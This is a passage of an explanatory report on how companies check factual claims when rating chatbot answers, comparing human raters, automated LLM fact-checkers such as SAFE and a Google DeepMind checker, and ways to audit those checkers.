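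Late checking also limits what reviewers can fix. IBM's reviewers could correct an answer or change which passages counted as relevant, but they couldn't add a missing passage or change a question, because that would have disrupted the rest of the conversation. They often had to reject conversations that were based on too little evidence.

The remedy is to return the verdict before the preference becomes final. This seems to conflict with keeping the checks independent, but the order of the steps can provide both:

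1. The rater compares the answers, flags any claims they doubt and records a provisional preference.
2. The checker examines the answers without seeing the preference or the flags, and records each error with its source and seriousness.
3. The rater sees the errors and sources, and then confirms or changes the preference.

For the Suez question, the rater might provisionally prefer A, receive an encyclopaedia entry that gives 1869, and switch to B. If the company saves both decisions, it can see how often an error changes the outcome. Raters also still look for errors, which Hosking and colleagues credited with making them give errors more weight in their overall judgement. The company can still use the flags to decide which answers to check, as long as the checker doesn't see which claims the rater doubted.

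Sending a comparison back to the rater after the fact-check takes longer, and the rater may no longer remember the answers. But most comparisons don't have to go back. If the checker finds an error only in the answer the rater had already rejected, the preference can stand. If 20 comparisons in 100 have an error in one answer, and the rater preferred that answer in half of them, only 10 need another decision.

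### One rater with too much to do

The case for a single accountable rater depends on that person having time to check. The two Suez answers together contain eight claims. At a minute each, checking them takes eight minutes, and the rater still has to consider tone and helpfulness. Some of Google's Bard tasks had a three-minute limit. In that time, a rater can check a few claims properly, glance at all of them, or decide by impression.

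Glancing over an answer may reveal few of its errors. In Cymek's mammogram experiment, people working alone under time pressure uncovered about 89 per cent of each image but found only 40 per cent of the target letters. They had uncovered most of the letters they missed but hadn't recognised them. An annotator could likewise read every sentence of an answer without noticing the false one.

In the worked example, the accountable rater misses 30 per cent of errors. If hurry raises that to 60 per cent, having raters check facts themselves lets through more errors than using a separate team, which lets through 56 per cent when raters relax and the team checks a one-tenth sample. The choice then depends on whether raters miss more errors when they rely on a checking team or when they have too much to do. No published experiment seems to have compared the two on chatbot answers.

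A company could also split the same eleven minutes per comparison between two people, giving a rater three minutes to judge quality and a checker eight minutes to verify the claims. If the checker sees every answer and misses 30 per cent of errors, then 30 per cent get through even if the rater ignores accuracy, the same share as with one unhurried rater. If the company later saves money by checking only half the answers, the share rises to 65 per cent.

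## Can automated checkers take over the fact-checking?

Software can check every answer a company collects, while a human team usually has time for only a sample. A checker built at Google DeepMind also judged sentences more accurately than ordinary paid raters, whether the raters worked alone or voted. But it was wrong about one sentence in eight, and more than half of its errors were in sentences where its confidence was fairly high. A company that sent people only the sentences where its confidence was low would miss those errors.

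### How a checker reaches a verdict

An automated checker is a language model that can search the web. The one that Jain and colleagues built takes one sentence at a time. Given the first sentence of answer A about the Suez Canal, it would go through five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims, such as that the canal opened in November 1867.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each search returns about five pages with a short extract from each, and the checker keeps searching until it has enough to decide.
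3. It picks out the most relevant quotations and lists them with their web addresses. A separate program confirms that each quotation matches the extract word for word.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim and gives a verdict. An encyclopaedia entry with the date November 1869 would make this claim inaccurate.
5. It combines the verdicts. The sentence is accurate only if every claim in it is.

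The researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to do this on examples written by people who had followed the same steps with the same search tool. They drew on an earlier checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Findeis, Weers and colleagues adapted SAFE for *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). They explain that it splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, drops any that are irrelevant to the question, and searches the web for support for the rest. The rewriting matters for answer B, because nobody can search for "It opened in 1869" without knowing what "it" is. According to Findeis and colleagues, Wei's team found that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators.

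Any of these steps can go wrong. If the checker overlooks a claim when it splits the text, no later step will catch it. A mistaken source, such as the travel brochure, can mislead the checker just as it can a person.

The rule for combining verdicts also affects the result. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims, and these mistakes are independent. If one rejected claim fails the whole text, a true sentence with two claims fails about 10 per cent of the time, and a true answer with 20 claims fails 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company that applies this rule to long answers will penalise many that contain no errors. Reporting the share of supported claims, as FActScore does, avoids this problem but treats a wrong drug dose and a wrong film date alike.

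The Google DeepMind checker also gives a confidence level for each verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded any output in the wrong format, and took the majority verdict of the rest, about 33 runs on average. Confidence is the share of those runs that agree with the majority. If 30 of 33 runs give the verdict "inaccurate" for the sentence about 1867, that verdict has 91 per cent confidence. Verdicts with higher confidence were right more often, so the researchers could use confidence to decide which sentences to send to people.

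### Combining the machine's verdicts with people's

Jain and colleagues tested the checker on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, collected in late 2023 and early 2024 when the app was still called Bard. They recruited the human raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

| Who gave the verdict | Sentences judged correctly |
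|---|---|
| One rater, on average | 75.1% |
| The majority of raters (5.5 ratings per sentence on average) | 80.6% |
| The checker | 87.7% |
| The checker, with a majority of raters deciding low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters also seeing the checker's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

In the two mixed arrangements, people decided the 280 sentences (about 15 per cent of the total) on which the checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The checker was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3 per cent. People were therefore worth consulting on these sentences, even though they were less accurate than the checker overall.

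By these percentages, the checker alone misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. Sending the doubtful ones to unaided raters reduced that to about 205, and showing the raters evidence reduced it to about 167. The improvement may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

Most of the remaining errors are in sentences no rater would see. Of the checker's 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences above the cut-off, where the checker's verdict was final. In the most accurate arrangement, these make up about three-quarters of the remaining errors, and better raters or better evidence for the doubtful cases cannot remove them.

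### Why showing the machine's verdict misled raters

Raters who take over the doubtful cases could see all or only part of the checker's output. The researchers compared nine such displays to a condition with no help, using a different group of raters for each of the ten conditions. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of these groups.

| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong | All 280 sentences |
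|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45 per cent is a calculation from the other published figures.)

Showing raters the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped them most when the checker was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. On sentences the checker had misjudged, these raters over-relied on it and did worse than raters with no help. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so their overall accuracy was not clearly better than with no help. Showing search results and quotations without a conclusion was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy.

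The way the sentences were selected for the raters explains much of this. Someone who copied the checker's verdicts would be right 88 per cent of the time on the full set, but only 60 per cent of the time on the doubtful sentences, where someone working unaided would be right more often. Raters who defer to the checker on the doubtful sentences don't provide the independent judgement they were asked for.

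Raters over-relied on the checker when its verdict came with its reasoning or its confidence, but not clearly when they saw the verdict alone. The effect of showing confidence is surprising, because the figure was never above 62 per cent for these sentences and should have made raters more careful. The researchers think that raters analyse evidence for themselves when it comes without a conclusion. Evidence can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, because the checker may have found the right page and misread it.

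Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much despite warnings and, in a further experiment, a bonus for accuracy. The display carried warnings in several places that the information could mislead raters, and it labelled each verdict as a prediction that might be incorrect. Raters could earn the bonus, equal to an hour's pay, by getting at least 80 per cent of their own verdicts right.

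Two other displays avoided over-reliance but gave no clear benefit. One showed only the search results, and the other showed the checker's arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy. Raters who saw both sides were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. This display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so some raters may have ignored it. The checker's training also hadn't prepared it to argue both sides.

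Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on a machine's advice if they had to make their own decision first. The same order is recommended for nurses' double checks.

### Why the help disappeared with practice

The benefit of showing evidence did not last. By the last round, the accuracy of individual unaided raters had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set of sentences, and from 67.3 per cent in the middle round to 74.1 per cent on the doubtful ones. Search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference, and raters who saw the checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, did worse than unaided raters, at 70.0 per cent.

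The researchers think practice is the likely reason. Many of the raters had already done this task, or similar ones for other teams at the company. Someone who has learned to search well may find the same pages without help, in which case the quotations add little. But the researchers did not test this explanation. The slower pace in that round may also have helped, and the most capable raters may have been more likely to return.

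These later results also make the 91.3 per cent harder to interpret. The 89.3 per cent used unaided ratings from the first round, but the 91.3 per cent used assisted ratings from a later round open to all earlier participants, so some of the 2-point gain may have come from practice. In the last round, when the researchers collected both kinds of rating together, the mixed arrangement reached 90.3 per cent with unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who saw evidence. It fell to 88.9 per cent when raters also saw the checker's verdicts and confidence.

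Evidence did help in the middle round, where separate groups worked with and without it at the same time. A company could therefore show search results and quotations to new raters, then test periodically whether experienced raters still benefit. Sending the doubtful sentences to people was worthwhile in every round, whether or not raters saw the evidence.

### How long does checking by hand take?

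The raters in the first round completed an average of 25.2 sentences an hour. At that pace, an answer of 20 sentences takes one person about 48 minutes:

20 / 25.2 × 60 ≈ 48 minutes

Comparing two such answers takes about an hour and 35 minutes. Some of Google's Bard contractors had three minutes per task, enough to check one sentence at this pace. Checking one 20-sentence answer would cost $12 to $20 at the $15 to $25 an hour that Min and colleagues paid their freelancers.

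The more accurate raters also took longer. In the last round they averaged 13.0 sentences an hour, so the same 20-sentence answer would take about 92 minutes. The table compares four arrangements at both speeds. It assumes that 15 per cent of the sentences are doubtful, as in the study, which is about three of the 20.

| Arrangement | Rater time at 25.2 sentences an hour | Rater time at 13.0 sentences an hour |
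|---|---|---|
| One rater checks every sentence | 48 minutes | 92 minutes |
| An average of 5.5 raters check every sentence | 4 hours 22 minutes | 8 hours 28 minutes |
| The checker goes first and one rater takes the doubtful sentences | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| The checker goes first and an average of 5.5 raters take the doubtful sentences | 38 minutes | 74 minutes |

When the checker goes first, one rater needs about a seventh of the time, but much of that saving disappears if several raters vote on each doubtful sentence. In the last round, voting raised the mixed arrangement's accuracy only from 89.7 to 90.3 per cent, so a single practised rater may be enough.

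These times are rough. The raters judged sentences from many different answers, and someone checking one answer from start to finish could work faster by using the same source for several sentences. Min and colleagues' freelancers needed only ten to sixteen minutes for a whole biography, though their task was easier. But doubtful sentences may take longer than average. Every kind of help from the checker also slowed the raters, and search results without selected quotations slowed them most.

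Automated checking can also take a lot of computation. The Google DeepMind checker needs 50 runs per sentence, or 1,000 for a 20-sentence answer. Faster designs exist, such as the one Meta built for training, which checked a whole answer in less than five seconds.

### Does a fact-check help a machine choose the better answer?

A company could also automate the preference rating and give the AI judge a fact-checking tool. Findeis and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and Apple, tested this approach. Their system first uses a language model to check whether an answer contains long factual passages, code or mathematics. If it does, the system runs the matching tool, which is a version of SAFE for facts and a program that executes code for the other two. A language model then uses the results to choose between the answers. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary AI judge.

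To test the fact-checking tool, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added errors to one of them by hand. A simple judge based on GPT-4o, asked only to pick the better answer, chose the unaltered answer 63 per cent of the time without the tool and 81 per cent with it. When given detailed instructions that included writing its own answer first, the same model reached 78 per cent without the tool and 80 per cent with it. Better instructions alone therefore produced most of the improvement that the tool gave the simple judge, at least for errors of this kind. Searching might help more with errors about obscure subjects, where the model's own answer would also be wrong.

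Three human annotators judged the same pairs, called 18 per cent of them ties, and chose correctly in about 77 per cent of the rest. The best results from the systems with tools were slightly better, but the test measured only whether a judge could identify the answer with the planted errors, not how well a judge weighs accuracy against a clear explanation.

Running code made a larger difference. The researchers paired correct solutions to difficult programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. Judges without tools picked the correct program in 26 to 42 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. With the tool, the judges with the simplest and the most detailed set-ups reached 71 and 72 per cent. The scores without tools may have been low partly because language models tend to favour text that resembles their own output, and the failed programs came from a model related to the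 judges.

Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the systems with tools made the correct choice only about 56 per cent of the time, and the judge with detailed instructions did better without a tool. On another set of problems, the tool gave better results than the same judge.

The tools sometimes made judgments less accurate. Accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points on simple programming problems, which the judges already handled well. It fell by less than 2 points on general chat and safety questions, where the system fell back on the ordinary judge about 74 per cent of the time. In 9 of the 30 failures the researchers examined, the system had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes checked facts when it should have chosen the answer that refused a dangerous request. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without a tool.

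These judges used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact scores. The comparison with better instructions is still useful because it shows that a company should try improving the instructions, which is cheaper, before paying for searches. Findeis and colleagues recommend using AI judges to complement human judgement, not replace it.

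### Checking only what could change the score

Checking every claim in a long report can waste effort on details that don't affect the evaluation. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective method on reports by "deep research" systems. An AI judge first scores a report from 1 to 5 on each of a list of criteria. For most criteria, it can request one narrow fact-check, but only if the result could change the score. It must quote the exact passage and explain which part of its reasoning depends on the answer. Criteria specifically about evidence get one check whenever the report contains something suitable to check.

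A second AI model then does the checking. It first reads the sources cited in that passage, and searches for others only if it needs them. It reports separately on whether the cited source supports the claim (groundedness) and whether the claim is true (factuality). A page that won't load counts as missing evidence, not as an error. The judge then keeps or changes its score, and has to name the new evidence behind any change.

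The researchers describe three cases in which fact-checking changed a report's score. A report on removing alcohol from wine described one piece of equipment but cited a study of a different technology, and its evidence score fell from 4 to 3. Another report was supposed to use only research from before May 2024 but relied on a study published that September, and its score also fell from 4 to 3. The third report explained why the monitoring program Prometheus can use more memory when it sends data elsewhere. The program's official documentation confirmed the explanation, and the score rose from 4 to 5, which could not have happened with a checker that only looks for errors.

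These corrections had no measurable effect on the overall result. The system agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86.25 per cent, both with and without the fact-checking results. One reason may be that the checks seldom changed a score enough to reverse the system's preference. Another is that human preferences are a poor test of fact-checking. A single reviewer judged each pair, and if that reviewer had missed the mismatched wine study, correcting for it would move the system's scores further from the reviewer's preference. Eighty pairs are also too few to detect a small benefit.

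Checking accounted for only about 16 per cent of the text that the AI models read and wrote in the recorded evaluation requests. But Wu and colleagues found that the checker confused publication years and, despite its instructions, sometimes caused lower scores because it couldn't open a source. They also point out that selective checking is not a full audit. A judge requests a check only when a claim seems doubtful to it, so a false claim that seems plausible may never reach the checker.

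### Who checks the checker?

A company that relies on an automated checker has to know how often the checker is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which covers the model's tests and risks, describes one attempt to find out. OpenAI used a language model with web access as a grader to find major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT's users. It then asked people to judge claims the grader had extracted, without showing them the grader's verdicts. The people agreed with the grader on 75 per cent of the claims. After examining the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

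That conclusion is plausible, since people often accept false claims, but the published description omits how many claims people judged, how much time they had and how OpenAI chose the claims. The selection matters because most claims in these answers were correct. In the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the grader marked 4.5 per cent of claims as incorrect for GPT-5's reasoning version and 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o. On a random sample of these claims, a person who accepted every claim without reading it would agree with the grader at least 87 per cent of the time. Agreement of 75 per cent therefore suggests that the sample contained unusually many errors or difficult claims, or that people rejected many claims the grader accepted.

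Looking only at disagreements also leaves out mistakes that the grader and the people share. Suppose, hypothetically, that they agree on 75 of 100 claims, and the grader is right in 17 of the 25 disagreements. If both are right whenever they agree, the grader is right on 92 claims and the people on 83. If both are wrong on 10 of the claims they agree on, those scores fall to 82 and 73. The grader is still more accurate, but its error rate rises from 8 to 18 per cent. The test also began with claims the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal any that the grader had overlooked.

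For a separate test on public questions, OpenAI used its o3 model as the grader. One step listed the relevant claims in an answer, and another used web search to check them in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. The grader saw the original question and the whole answer along with each batch. This context helps it interpret a claim such as "It opened in 1869", but also exposes it to any persuasive wording around the claim. o3 graded its own answers as well as those of GPT-5. A model may overlook mistakes that it would make itself, though web search should reduce this risk.

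The Google DeepMind results also rest on human labels, so the checker's 87.7 per cent measures how often it agreed with the trained raters who supplied them. If a share g of the labels is wrong and the checker's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its true accuracy is

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − g) / (1 − 2g)

With 5 per cent of labels wrong, this gives a true accuracy of (0.877 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 92 per cent. But the trained raters' mistakes and the checker's may well be related. If both rely on the same incorrect web page, the checker's error is counted as correct, and its true accuracy could be lower than the measured 87.7 per cent.

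Jain and colleagues asked raters to avoid the rating "Can't confidently assess" and counted it as wrong, so their results can't show whether such ratings would help pick out sentences for a specialist.

Regular audits should cover the checker's confident verdicts, since these include most of the errors that would otherwise remain. If about 7.6 per cent of these verdicts are wrong, as the Google DeepMind figures imply, a company needs to check roughly 300 at random to measure the error rate to within 3 percentage points. One person could do that in about 12 hours at 25.2 sentences an hour.

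Ordinary raters would struggle with this audit because they are less accurate than the checker. The checker would have misjudged about 23 of the 300 sentences. A rater who is right three times out of four would catch about 17 of those errors but would also object to about 69 of the 277 correct verdicts, so only about one objection in five would be valid. Someone more skilled would then have to compare the evidence on both sides, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did when they audited a machine's verdicts. This second review would take nearly six hours for the 86 objections if each took roughly four minutes, the time Seo and colleagues spent on each disputed label.
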